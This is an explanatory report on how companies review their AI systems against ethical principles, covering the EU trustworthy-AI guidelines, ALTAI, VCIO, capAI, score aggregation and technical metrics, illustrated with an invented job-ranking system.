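# Trustworthiness reviews of AI systems in companies: principles, criteria and evidence

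## What a trustworthiness review is and where its principles come from

In a trustworthiness review, a company checks one of its own AI systems against a set of ethical principles to decide whether to release, change or drop it. Such reviews spread after 2018, when large companies began to publish principles for AI and the European Commission convened a group of experts to write a common set. The principles are short and general, and most of them predate the AI industry and come from medical ethics and human rights.

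An invented example shows the parts of a review. A software company has built a system that ranks job applications. A recruiter who receives 600 applications for a post runs them through the system and reads the top 40. The engineers trained the system on several years of their customers' hiring decisions, and the recruiters who tried it like it. Before the company can sell it more widely, someone there has to approve it.

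The recruiters' *trust* is an attitude towards the system. The person who must decide needs to know about *trustworthiness*, the properties of the system and its maker that would justify relying on it. Either can easily exist without the other. Recruiters could trust a system that pushes down everyone with a career gap, because they never see the application in position 400. Applicants could distrust a system that treats them better than a tired human reader would. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 AI ethics guidelines and found that several, especially from companies, recommend fostering public trust through education. A smaller number warn that trust may weaken scrutiny of the firms that make the systems.

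Suppose the company has publicly committed itself to fairness. That is a *principle*, a general ethical commitment that doesn't specify how anyone would check it. From it the company derives a more specific *requirement*, that the ranking must not put applicants at a disadvantage because of their sex, ethnic origin or disability. This is still too vague for a reviewer to answer yes or no. A *criterion* is a condition that a reviewer can judge as met or not met, together with the evidence needed to decide. One criterion might be that, in a test on 5,000 past applications, women reach the top of the list at no less than nine tenths of the rate of equally qualified men. Much of the ethical judgment lies in choosing the nine-tenths threshold and deciding what "equally qualified" means.

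An *assessment* is any structured check of the system against requirements. It is a *self-assessment* if the engineers who built the ranking do it; they know the system best, but they also most want to launch it. It is an *audit* if people who did not build the system do it, internal when they are colleagues from another department and external when they are outsiders. A *review* is an assessment that the company runs and uses to make a decision, so a questionnaire that is simply filed away after launch does not count as one. Many companies use the term *responsible AI* for the staff, rules and processes that are supposed to ensure assessments inform decisions.

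### Why the story starts in 2018

According to *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a European network of robotics researchers announced 13 principles of robot ethics as early as 2004. But 88 percent of the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected appeared after 2016, and they name Google and SAP, the German software firm, among the companies that released principles in 2018. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of such documents at Harvard, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of "a new set of AI principles every other day". This timing matters for company reviews because once a firm publishes principles, people inside and outside it can judge its products against them.

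Companies' commitments to principles also made critics suspicious. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, pointed out that these commitments give policy-makers a reason not to regulate. The suspicion is hard to dismiss, and one can only settle it by looking at what the companies did with their principles.

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group issued draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the final version, which became a common reference for reviewers and supplies much of their vocabulary.

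The Guidelines define trustworthy AI by three components. The system should be *lawful*, complying with all applicable laws; *ethical*, respecting ethical principles and values; and *robust*, working reliably both technically and in the social setting where people use it. The job-ranking system could meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it might break no law but rank good candidates far too low whenever they upload an unusual file format.

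Under the ethical component the group put four principles:

- *Respect for human autonomy*: people who deal with an AI system should keep the power to make their own decisions.
- *Prevention of harm*: the system should not injure people in body or mind, or make an existing harm worse.
- *Fairness*: the system should spread benefits and burdens justly, without unfair bias, and people should be able to contest what it decides about them.
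- *Explicability*: people should be able to find out what the system is for, how it reached a result and who answers for it.

From these the group derived seven requirements, which are what reviewers mostly work with:

- *Human agency and oversight*: the system should help people make informed decisions, and a human being should be able to supervise it and step in.
- *Technical robustness and safety*: the system should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
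- *Privacy and data governance*: the makers should protect personal data, look after its quality and control who gets access to it.
- *Transparency*: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its limits are and, in terms they can follow, why it decided as it did.
- *Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness*: the system should be free of unfair bias and open to everyone, including people with disabilities.
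- *Societal and environmental well-being*: the makers should consider the effects on society, on other living beings and on future generations.
- *Accountability*: somebody should be responsible for the system and its results, outsiders should be able to audit it, and people whom it harms should have a way to get redress.

The seven requirements are not equally important for every product. For a system that ranks job applications, non-discrimination and redress matter most, and a reviewer could probably cover the environment in a paragraph. The Guidelines came with a draft list of questions for checking the requirements. After a trial from June to December 2019, the group turned the list into a self-assessment questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which it published in July 2020.

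### What medicine and human rights supplied

Three of the group's four principles come almost unchanged from *principlism*, an approach medical ethicists have long used. Its core principles are beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. Mittelstadt recounts how it grew out of abuses in medical research. Nazi experiments on human beings led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study, in which American researchers left Black men untreated to watch the disease progress, and other abuses led to the US National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978. Until then, the medical profession had thought mostly about how a good doctor should behave. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, told physicians to maximise benefit and minimise harm, and took a paternalistic view of both. Principlism gave doctors and ethics committees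 a common language for saying what was wrong with a practice.

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) applies the four medical principles to AI. Floridi and Cowls reviewed six prominent statements on AI from 2017 and 2018, which together contained 47 principles, and found that these four covered most of their content. They proposed a fifth principle, *explicability*, to cover the rest, which concerned how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They argue that the other four depend on it, because people need some understanding of what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm, and need to know how it would decide before they can sensibly hand a decision over to it. *AI4People*, published in November 2018, had already offered a similar synthesis, in time for the expert group to use it.

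Explicability's place on the list is disputable. Jobin and colleagues report the argument that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself, but a condition that helps or hinders the other principles. The hiring case partly supports this, since an applicant who receives a clear explanation of an unfair rejection has still been rejected unfairly. A reviewer who scores explanations separately, as one requirement among seven, can forget what the explanations are for. The expert group's four principles also omit beneficence, which survives mainly in the requirement about societal and environmental well-being. A reviewer who follows the Guidelines will therefore spend far more time asking whether a product does harm than whether it does any good.

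The second source is human rights. The expert group tied its principles to the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. It linked autonomy to dignity and liberty, prevention of harm to the integrity of body and mind, fairness to non-discrimination, and explicability to the rights that concern justice. Other documents start from rights directly, such as the Toronto Declaration from the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International, which deals with equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. The two traditions can lead a reviewer to somewhat different judgments. Principlism encourages weighing principles against each other, so a reviewer might accept a modest loss of privacy for a large gain in safety. Under a rights approach, the person whose privacy is reduced may object to that trade.

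Mittelstadt's main argument is that the medical model does not carry over very far to AI. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. The makers of the job-ranking system owe theirs to shareholders, and their customer is the employer, not the applicant, who has the most to lose. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, proven ways of turning principles into daily practice, and bodies that can strike off a bad practitioner. In Mittelstadt's view, AI development had none of these to a comparable degree.

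Medicine faces commercial pressures too, since hospitals have budgets and drug companies have shareholders, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding the patient's interests. That contrast with AI was fair in 2019 but is weaker now that the European Union has an AI Act with binding duties. The point about method has held up better. Mittelstadt notes that even in medicine, clinicians rarely reason from the four principles at the bedside. They follow institutional policies and precedents from earlier cases, which other people worked out with the principles in mind. If this is how principles come to affect practice, a company that has adopted a list of them still has the harder task of working out such policies and precedents.

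### Counting the guidelines

As lists of principles multiplied, researchers began to count what was on them. Besides the two comparisons already mentioned, Fjeld and colleagues published the Harvard study *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues published a larger study, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), which also summarises the Harvard results. *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, a newer study of how organisations' policies differ by sector, reports the ranking from *Worldwide AI ethics*.

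| Study | Documents | Principles identified | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | 5, condensed from 47 | Each of the five appears in almost every document |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | Transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | Fairness (100%), privacy (97%), accountability (97%), transparency (94%), safety and security (81%) |
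| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | Transparency first; five others in more than half of the documents, among them reliability and safety, and justice |

Fairness, transparency, accountability and safety come near the top of every count, and privacy does in most. Floridi and Cowls called the overlap in their sample "impressive and reassuring". But Jobin and colleagues found no principle that all 84 documents shared. Freedom and autonomy, which the European group put first, appeared in only 34 of them, and solidarity appeared in six.

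There are reasons to discount the agreement a little. The studies are not independent, because all six of the documents that Floridi and Cowls analysed are also among the 84, and so is *AI4People*, which is a digest of those six. Guideline writers also read one another, and a principle that five committees copied from a sixth will look like agreement among six. The categories are also broad. Jobin and colleagues filed mentions of equality, bias, diversity, accessibility, consistency, redress and the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness". A document that mentions only consistent treatment and one that mentions only compensation would both count as endorsing fairness.

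The samples also lean towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the 84 documents, and none came from an individual African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues tried to correct this by covering 37 countries on six continents, but they included only texts available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish.

### One word, several demands

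The counts record which words the documents use, but Jobin and colleagues found less agreement when they examined what those words meant. Under transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, others how they use data, and others a system's limitations or even who has invested in it. To achieve transparency, companies tended to suggest technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations suggested audits. On justice, companies wrote a good deal about fairness and unwanted bias but much less about discrimination, the term with a body of law behind it.

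Two documents can both contain a principle of privacy and interpret it very differently. Corrêa and colleagues cite an example from the Harvard study. A 2018 Chinese white paper accepted that AI may obtain more information about people than they had consented to give, whereas an Indian strategy paper wanted the public to become aware enough to give meaningful consent.

Even within one company, people who support fairness can mean different things by it. Suppose three people review the job-ranking system. One checks whether men and women reach the top 40 at similar rates, another whether a rejected applicant can have a person look again, and the third whether someone who uses a screen reader can fill in the form. The system might pass any one of these checks and fail the other two, so the reviewers could honestly disagree about whether it is fair. Principles also conflict with each other.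 To find out whether the ranking works against an ethnic minority, the company needs to know which applicants belong to it, and many applicants would rather not say. Jobin and colleagues found the same conflict across the guidelines, between calls for larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias and calls for people to control their own data.

Mittelstadt calls words such as fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people can interpret them in conflicting ways because of their political and philosophical beliefs. On this account, parties agree on the principles partly because the wording is vague, since a text becomes more abstract as more parties have to sign it, until there is little left to object to. A defender can answer that medicine's four principles are just as abstract and have been useful for decades as a common language. That seems right,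 but widespread support for fairness does not justify the nine tenths in the job-ranking criterion. Mittelstadt argues that each step from principle to norm to practical requirement needs its own justification, which general agreement on the principles does not provide.

Seven years later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the complaint that the documents never converged on how to put any principle into practice. Governments have the same trouble with their own plans. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that strategies within the European Union align well on regulatory and economic goals but diverge on human-centric principles. It also warns that "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without substantive follow-through, could erode public trust in the strategies.

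### What kinds of evidence there are

Different kinds of evidence help show whether company reviews follow through on principles. A technical test can establish whether a system meets a criterion on the data the testers used, such as whether women reach the top 40 as often as equally qualified men. A company's own records show what steps its reviewers are meant to take and which decisions the company is willing to make public. Case reports, in which assessors describe one complete assessment, show how people get from the first question to a verdict and where they get stuck.

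Researchers have to interview or survey staff to find out what happens in an ordinary week as a launch date approaches, and they learn only what staff remember and are willing to say. Experiments are the best way to test whether a review changes a decision, or whether two reviewers of the same system agree. Outside audits can show whether people with no product to ship reach the same verdict as the company. Cases where managers overruled or bypassed a review, or where reviewers approved something they should have stopped, show how reviews can fail but not how often, because reviews that work rarely make the news.

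## How a principle becomes a question that a reviewer can answer

Somebody has to decide which test result would be good enough before a result can count for or against an AI system. For a principle such as fairness, this means going from the principle to a requirement, a sub-requirement, a question, the evidence that would answer it, a threshold and then a decision. Each step involves a judgement that the previous step does not determine. Several groups have published methods for taking these steps, and the methods differ considerably in how far through the sequence they go.

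### Fairness in the job-ranking system

The company that built the job-ranking system has publicly committed to fairness and has to decide whom that commitment protects. The employers who buy the system might say that it is fair if it never ranks a strong candidate too low. The company decides that it owes fairness to applicants, and from this it derives its requirement about sex, ethnic origin and disability. The requirement does not cover age, and a 58-year-old applicant could reasonably ask who decided to leave it out.

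The requirement covers several different failings, so the company splits it into sub-requirements: the ranking should not favour one group over another, everyone should be able to fill in the form, and a rejected applicant should be able to have a person review the decision. These need different kinds of check. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, divide Australia's eight official AI principles in a similar way. They treat five, including fairness, privacy and reliability, much like the qualities that engineers design into any software and then test. They treat the other three, transparency, contestability and accountability, as matters of governance, which a company meets by providing a function or making someone answerable. A reviewer can therefore judge the ranking by its results, but for the appeal has to check that it exists and that someone responds to it.

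The next step is to word the question. "Did you test the ranking for bias?" only establishes whether a test took place, so a company can truthfully answer yes even if the test found severe bias. "Do equally qualified women and men reach the top 40 at similar rates?" is about the system itself, but it is much harder to answer because someone has to define "equally qualified" and "similar".

The choice of evidence determines the first definition. Suppose the company asks two experienced recruiters to read its 5,000 past applications with the names removed and mark everyone who meets the requirements of the post. They mark 800 women and 1,200 men. The system ranks 96 of those women (12 percent) and 168 of those men (14 percent) in the top 40 for their post. The women's rate is 0.86 times the men's.

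The company could also count everyone the employer invited to an interview at the time as qualified, which takes less work because the records already exist. By this definition, 500 women and 1,100 men are qualified, and the system ranks 70 of the women and 165 of the men in the top 40. The rates are now 14 and 15 percent, a ratio of 0.93. If employers used to overlook good female candidates, this definition hides it, because those women no longer count as qualified.

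With a threshold of nine tenths, the system fails on the recruiters' definition and passes on the employers'. The threshold is itself a choice. Only 96 of the women whom the recruiters passed reached the top, so the measured ratio of 0.86 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.68 to 1.08 (95 percent interval). The reviewer must therefore decide whether the company has to show that the ratio is at least 0.9 or a critic has to show that it is lower, because the data establish neither. The company cannot calculate any ratio for disability, because it never asked applicants about it.

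If the system fails a criterion, managers still have to decide what to do. They could drop the system, retrain it to ignore career gaps and test it again, or sell it with an instruction that recruiters read beyond the top 40. They should have decided in advance whether one failure blocks the release or good results elsewhere can outweigh it.

### ALTAI and its tree of questions

In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its seven requirements into questions and left the remaining steps to the company. The list divides the requirements among 19 sub-headings, each with one or more questions, many of which have follow-up questions.

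Fairness has three sub-headings: avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility and universal design, and stakeholder participation. The first contains five main questions, about the company's strategy against bias, the diversity of the people in its data, the training of its developers, the means of reporting a problem, and its definition of fairness. The follow-up questions on that definition are whether the company considered other definitions, consulted the affected communities, has a way to measure fairness as defined, and set up mechanisms to ensure it.

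These are good questions for the job-ranking company, because honest answers would show that it had two definitions of "equally qualified" to choose from and that nobody had consulted any applicants. But the company would give the same answers whether its ratio was 0.86 or 0.5, because it would still have a definition and a metric. Most of the questions in ALTAI begin with "Did you", and the answers show what the company did about a risk but seldom how large the risk still is.

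The questions about explanations have a smaller gap. In its introduction to them, the group states that people affected by a decision must, as far as possible, be able to understand it so that they can contest it. But the questions cover only whether the company explained the decisions to "the users" and whether the users understood. The user of the job-ranking system is the recruiter, so a company could answer yes to both questions even if no applicant had ever received an explanation.

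The group recommends that a team that includes developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the staff who will use the system fill in the list, after first assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights. Organisations may pick the questions that suit their product and add others. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Leaving out thresholds also lets the same list serve very different products. Assessors have used it on a car-braking system, for which a nine-tenths rule about women and men would be useless.

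The 2019 pilot of the draft questions shaped the final list. Anyone could fill in a questionnaire, with separate versions for technical and non-technical readers, or send in examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance, an online forum. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also drew on in-depth interviews with 50 selected companies. According to the group's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the feedback pointed to four areas for improvement: feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules and practices.

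The group responded by shortening the list, removing questions that overlapped, and separating legal obligations from recommendations. It added jumps so that readers can skip questions that do not apply, based on their earlier answers. It also removed some adjectives that readers could interpret as they liked, but the final version still contains questions about "adequate" logging, a "proper" procedure and "appropriate" training material.

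A pilot of this kind is a good way to learn which questions companies find tedious or obscure, but it is much less useful for judging whether the answers are any good. To judge that, the group would have had to compare the answers of two teams that had assessed the same system separately.

### VCIO, which adds evidence and grades

In the same year, the German AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) went further by introducing the VCIO model, which has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. A *value* is a general concern such as justice, close to what this report calls a principle. *Criteria* define when a system fulfils or violates the value. People can rarely observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they rely on *indicators*, which the group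 mostly words as questions. The *observables* are the possible findings for each indicator, ordered from best to worst.

The group drafted 18 indicators for justice. One is whether anyone can start a bias assessment and have a complaint processed. The best finding is yes, the middle one is that complainants must first prove they were personally affected, and the worst is no. A reviewer can check this by reading the job-ranking company's complaints page, which is better than asking the company whether it takes complaints seriously.

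The group insists that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one, and illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, one of its members. Everyone around a lake wants good water, but those who drink it want little phosphate, while those who fish need more because the food chain of the fish depends on it. Both sides can accept the same phosphate measurement and disagree about whether the water is good. Reviewers of the job-ranking system could likewise disagree over a top 40 with 14 women, if one wants equal chances for equally qualified applicants and another wants the list to mirror the people who applied.

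The indicators cover both the system and the company's process for building it. The group worried that checking only the process may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. It also wanted to describe a system separately from judging it. The description would be a label with a grade for each of six values, modelled on the energy label for fridges. The Bertelsmann Stiftung stresses that the label would not be a yes/no seal.

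Regulators or buyers would base the verdict on the context. They would place each use of AI in one of five classes according to how badly it could harm people and how much those people depend on the decision. They could then demand minimum grades for the riskier classes, and they would allow no algorithmic decisions in the highest class. By this reasoning, the job-ranking system is a greater concern if every employer in an industry buys it than if only one does, because a rejected applicant could not avoid it by applying to another one.

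Two years later VDE turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, with the help of experts from companies such as Siemens, SAP and BASF. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) covers five values and now places environmental matters under fairness. It gives each indicator a scale from A to G and describes what earns a grade. On the question of fairness metrics, a company with one metric gets an E. To get an A, it needs several metrics that fully match its definition of fairness throughout the system's life. It must also have developed them with the people affected and documented them for the public.

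This is far more specific than ALTAI, and two reviewers could probably agree on the grade. But none of these grades depends on the metrics' results. The job-ranking company could measure a ratio of 0.5, publish it and still earn its A. In the fairness part of the specification, numerical thresholds appear only for electricity. A company gets a B if at least 99 percent of the power for its data centres is renewable, a C for 80 percent, and so on down to a G below 20. Thresholds are easier to set for electricity because engineers agree on how to measure it, whereas the right fairness metric varies from product to product. Still, the specification leaves the most contentious threshold to the company, and it sets no minimum grade for any value.

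### capAI, which follows a system from design to retirement

The main contribution of *capAI* (2022) is to specify who should answer which question and when, which neither ALTAI nor VCIO does. It is a procedure for companies that had to prepare for the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. Luciano Floridi, a former member of the expert group, helped write it. The procedure consists of an internal review protocol, a datasheet for a public EU database, and an optional scorecard for customers that lists the system's purpose, the company's values, the data used and the person responsible.

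The protocol contains 40 items across five stages of a system's life. For most items, it specifies the supporting evidence and who should supply it.

| Stage | Items | Example of an item | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | The company has defined performance criteria | Requirement specification | Project manager |
| Development | 11 | The team has checked whether the data are representative, relevant and complete | Data impact assessment | Project manager |
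| Evaluation | 11 | The team has tested the model on extreme values and protected attributes, such as sex | Short description of the results | Data scientist |
| Operation | 7 | The company has a plan for changes in the data and for the model's decay | Outline of monitoring, for example with critical thresholds | Product owner |
| Retirement | 2 | The company has assessed the risks of switching the system off | Documentation of those risks | Product owner |

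A company has to set its performance criteria at the design stage, before its staff check the model against them in training, on test data and in real use. *capAI* justifies this order on the grounds that data scientists and managers under time pressure may be tempted to rationalise a system's performance afterwards. If the job-ranking company had not fixed the meaning of "equally qualified" before the test, for example, staff with a launch date to meet could have chosen the employers' definition because it gives 0.93.

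*capAI* gives less guidance on fairness itself. One design item is that the company has assessed the application against its ethical values, and the evidence for this is an "ethical assessment". That single item covers every step from principle to threshold. The project manager, who leads the development, has to vouch for it and 14 other items. *capAI* also states that an audit requires independence from the people being audited. A company that only collects the 40 answers has therefore carried out a self-assessment, and for an audit someone outside the team would have to check the project manager's evidence.

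### Adding up the answers

Once a reviewer has results for every requirement, someone has to combine them into one decision, and the method they use can matter more than any single result. Suppose reviewers score the job-ranking system from 0 to 1 on each of the seven requirements, giving it 0.9 on six and 0.3 on fairness. The table shows the outcome under four rules.

| Rule | Result | What the rule assumes |
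|---|---|---|
| The average must reach 0.8 | 0.81, pass | A gain on any requirement makes up for an equal loss on any other |
| The average must reach 0.8, with fairness counted twice | 0.75, fail | Gains elsewhere can still make up for unfairness, at twice the price |
| Every requirement must reach 0.5 | Fairness has 0.3, fail | Nothing makes up for a score below the floor, and scores above it make no difference |
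| Every requirement must reach 0.5 and the average 0.8 | Fairness has 0.3, fail | Trade is acceptable, but only above the floor |

The pass under the plain average depends on the choice of weights. It becomes a fail if fairness counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each other requirement, and hardly anyone could justify choosing a weight of 1.1 over one of 1.3. Under the plain average, even a system that scores zero on fairness passes comfortably if it has perfect scores on the other six requirements, because its average is 0.86.

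Floors can also produce odd results. With a floor of 0.5, a mediocre system that scores 0.5 on all seven requirements passes, while one that scores 0.9 on six and 0.49 on the seventh fails. Floors suit people who think in terms of rights, since excellent data protection does not compensate an applicant for discrimination, while averages suit those who think of ethics as weighing goods against each other. For a system that affects people's livelihoods, combining a floor with an average seems the most defensible of the four methods, although whoever sets the floor at 0.5 still has to justify that value.

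Hauschke and Hildebrandt avoid the worst of the problem by grading each of the five values separately, with no overall score. Within each value, however, they convert the grades from A to G into scores from 0 to 6, average the indicators to grade each criterion, and then average the criteria. They also mark certain indicators as "negative anchors". If one of these gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G.

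Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecology. A company that did nothing about bias but treats its suppliers' workers well and runs on green power would score 6 on the first criterion and 0 on the other two. The average is 2, which is a C for fairness. Customers who read the label could not tell that the C came from the company's scores on working conditions and ecology.

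The AI Ethics Impact Group, which is behind VCIO, had recognized the difficulty. It described indicators as necessary conditions that cannot substitute for one another, but left room for findings to compensate for each other or to have "killer" effects. *capAI* instead uses a cone with legal compliance at the bottom, technical robustness above it and ethical norms on top. A company can reach each layer only through the one below, so good ethics cannot make up for breaking the law.

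All of these rules assume that a 0.9 for privacy and a 0.3 for fairness are on the same scale. There is little reason to believe this if the scores are just the share of ALTAI questions that the company answered with yes.

### Computing the score

Some researchers hope to automate part of this judgement. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) applies two algorithms for ranking web pages to the requirements in ALTAI. PageRank treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. TrustRank starts from a few pages that people have picked as trustworthy and passes that trust along links to other pages.

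In place of web pages, Papademas and colleagues use the parts of an AI system and the aspects of a requirement, such as traceability and explainability under transparency. An arrow from one to another means that the first relies on the second. The PageRank of a node *p* is then

PR(*p*) = (1 − α)/*N* + α · Σ PR(*q*)/L(*q*),

where *N* is the number of nodes, the sum covers every node *q* with an arrow to *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of arrows that leave *q*. The factor α is usually 0.85. TrustRank replaces the first term with 1 − α for the trusted nodes and with zero for all others. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle, and rescales them so that they add up to 1.

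Comparing the two scores is useful because it identifies components that much of the system relies on but that have few connections to anything trusted. These components have a high PageRank and a low TrustRank, and Papademas and colleagues recommend monitoring them. In the job-ranking system, one might be the software that extracts text from uploaded CVs, which every ranking depends on and which perhaps nobody has checked since the first week.

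The method is much weaker as a measure of trustworthiness. Papademas and colleagues tried it only on invented systems, and in their transparency example the result depends heavily on what they chose to trust at the start. When they trusted the three aspects of transparency, traceability scored 0.48 and explainability 0.26. When they trusted three components instead, traceability fell to 0.11 and explainability was 0.27, so explainability now scored higher.

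They acknowledge that picking the trusted nodes is subjective, and that a map of connections cannot capture everything that makes a system trustworthy. A more basic problem is that the calculation uses no test results. If the ratio of women to men in the ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.5, every score would stay the same unless somebody redrew the arrows or changed the list of trusted nodes. The scores also always add up to 1, so each is only a part's share of the total, and a reviewer cannot compare it with a minimum such as 0.5.

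### Whether principles can do the job at all

Mittelstadt concluded in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, partly because AI development had no proven methods for putting them into practice. ALTAI, VCIO and *capAI* are attempts to supply such methods, but they are not necessarily proven. Even a well-built questionnaire does not change whose interests a company serves.

Zhu and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis, but argue that researchers have concentrated too narrowly on properties of the finished product that one can guarantee mathematically, and have neglected the process of development. They add that nobody can completely specify in advance what an AI system should and should not do, so companies need to keep monitoring it after release. Their argument is persuasive up to a point, because the job-ranking company could not have chosen a sensible threshold without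 a process for choosing it. But a well-staffed compliance department can produce any amount of evidence about process, so such evidence can only supplement the measured ratio.

Another reply is that law can provide the accountability that principles lack. *capAI* takes this view and builds its protocol around the duties and fines in the draft AI Act. This answers part of Mittelstadt's argument, since a company facing a large fine has a reason to care about applicants even if they are not its customers. But the company still has to choose which definition of "equally qualified" to use.

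Jess Whittlestone and colleagues raised a related objection in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019). They argued that principles are too broad to guide action and conflict as soon as people apply them, so ethicists should focus on the tensions between them. One of their examples is the tension between using algorithms to make decisions more accurate and treating people fairly and equally. A list of requirements can hide such conflicts because each requirement has its own page and questions.

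The newer methods allow for conflicts between values. *capAI* acknowledges that no solution will satisfy every ethical concern and says companies should state their trade-offs explicitly. Hauschke and Hildebrandt include an indicator for whether a company has identified and justified these trade-offs, and reserve the top grades for companies that did so together with the people affected. The AI Ethics Impact Group goes furthest and proposes two ways of ranking conflicting values: starting with the most urgent problem, or giving priority to whatever keeps more options open.

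The job-ranking company can apply the rule about open options to its dilemma about asking applicants for their ethnic origin. If it never asks, it gives up the option of discovering a bias against a minority, but if it asks and keeps the answers, applicants lose the option of keeping their origin private. The rule therefore supports both sides, but it points towards a compromise in which the company asks on a separate, voluntary form, uses the answers only for the test and then deletes them. Some applicants will decline, and they may well be those with most reason to expect discrimination, so the ratio the company calculates will be less reliable than the one for women and men.

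## What technical tests can measure for each requirement

The ratio between women and men in the job ranking is one of the more mature measurements a reviewer can ask for, but several of the seven requirements have nothing comparable. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications to find ways of scoring an AI system on each requirement. They mostly use "metric" to mean a number that can be calculated from interactions with the system. They found many metrics for fairness and robustness, a handful for privacy and transparency, and none for human agency, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being. Papademas and colleagues (2025) described much the same divide between guidelines, which cover all the requirements without quantifying them, and technical tools,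 which quantify only parts of them.

| Requirement | What testers can measure | What reviewers mostly judge from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Performance on new or altered inputs; share of attacks that succeed | Fallback plans |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Differences between groups in selection and errors | Accessibility; whether affected people had a say |
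| Privacy and data governance | How much the system reveals about people in its training data | Consent; who has access to the data |
| Transparency | How much the maker discloses; what drove a single result | Whether the people affected can understand and contest a decision |
| Human agency and oversight | Users' ratings of how much control they have | When a person must step in; staff training; means of stopping the system |
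| Societal and environmental well-being | Amount of computation used in training | Effects on jobs, culture and democracy |
| Accountability | No established measure | Records of decisions; handling of risks and complaints |

The survey's "none" is slightly overstated, since the survey mentions counting the mathematical operations in a model's training instead of estimating the energy used. Companies could also measure human oversight. The job-ranking company could plant ten obviously wrong rankings among 200 and count how many of them the recruiters overrule. Without a test like that, a reviewer can check whether the company trained its recruiters to supervise the system, but not whether they do so.

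### Robustness, privacy and explanations

A robust system keeps working when its inputs differ from those its makers expected. A technical report from the International Organization for Standardization describes methods for assessing neural networks, including comparing a statistical measure with a target and testing the system in real or simulated conditions. For the job ranking, a tester could save the 5,000 past applications in a different file format, rank them again and count how many applicants move by more than 50 places.

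Security tests count successful attacks, so the result depends on which attacks the testers thought of. McCormack and Bendechache describe a test by Abramson and colleagues, who counted how often malicious agents gained access to a model with credentials the agents had made themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues pointed out that this count misses attackers who take over a trusted participant and use genuine credentials. Some safety scores rest on judgement rather than measurement. For the Risk Priority Number, for example, someone has to rate how severe, how likely and how detectable a failure is, and the score combines those ratings.

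For privacy, the best-defined measure is *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, and a procedure *M* that adds some randomness to its output. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

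Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding or removing one applicant's record can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148, which gives very little protection. A lower ε requires more randomness and usually reduces accuracy, and the definition does not set an acceptable value. Testers can also attack a finished model, for instance by trying to work out whether a particular CV was in the training data. Murakonda and colleagues built a tool, ML Privacy Meter, that quantifies such risks. A company could pass both kinds of test even if it had no right to collect the data.

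Explanations are harder to score. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each part of an application contributed to its score. SHAP takes the difference between this score and the average score and divides it among the parts, while LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on similar applications. McCormack and Bendechache found no agreement on what counts as an explanation of a system whose workings nobody can inspect. They suggest checking whether a company uses such tools, and report that researchers often ask users how much they trust the system's results.

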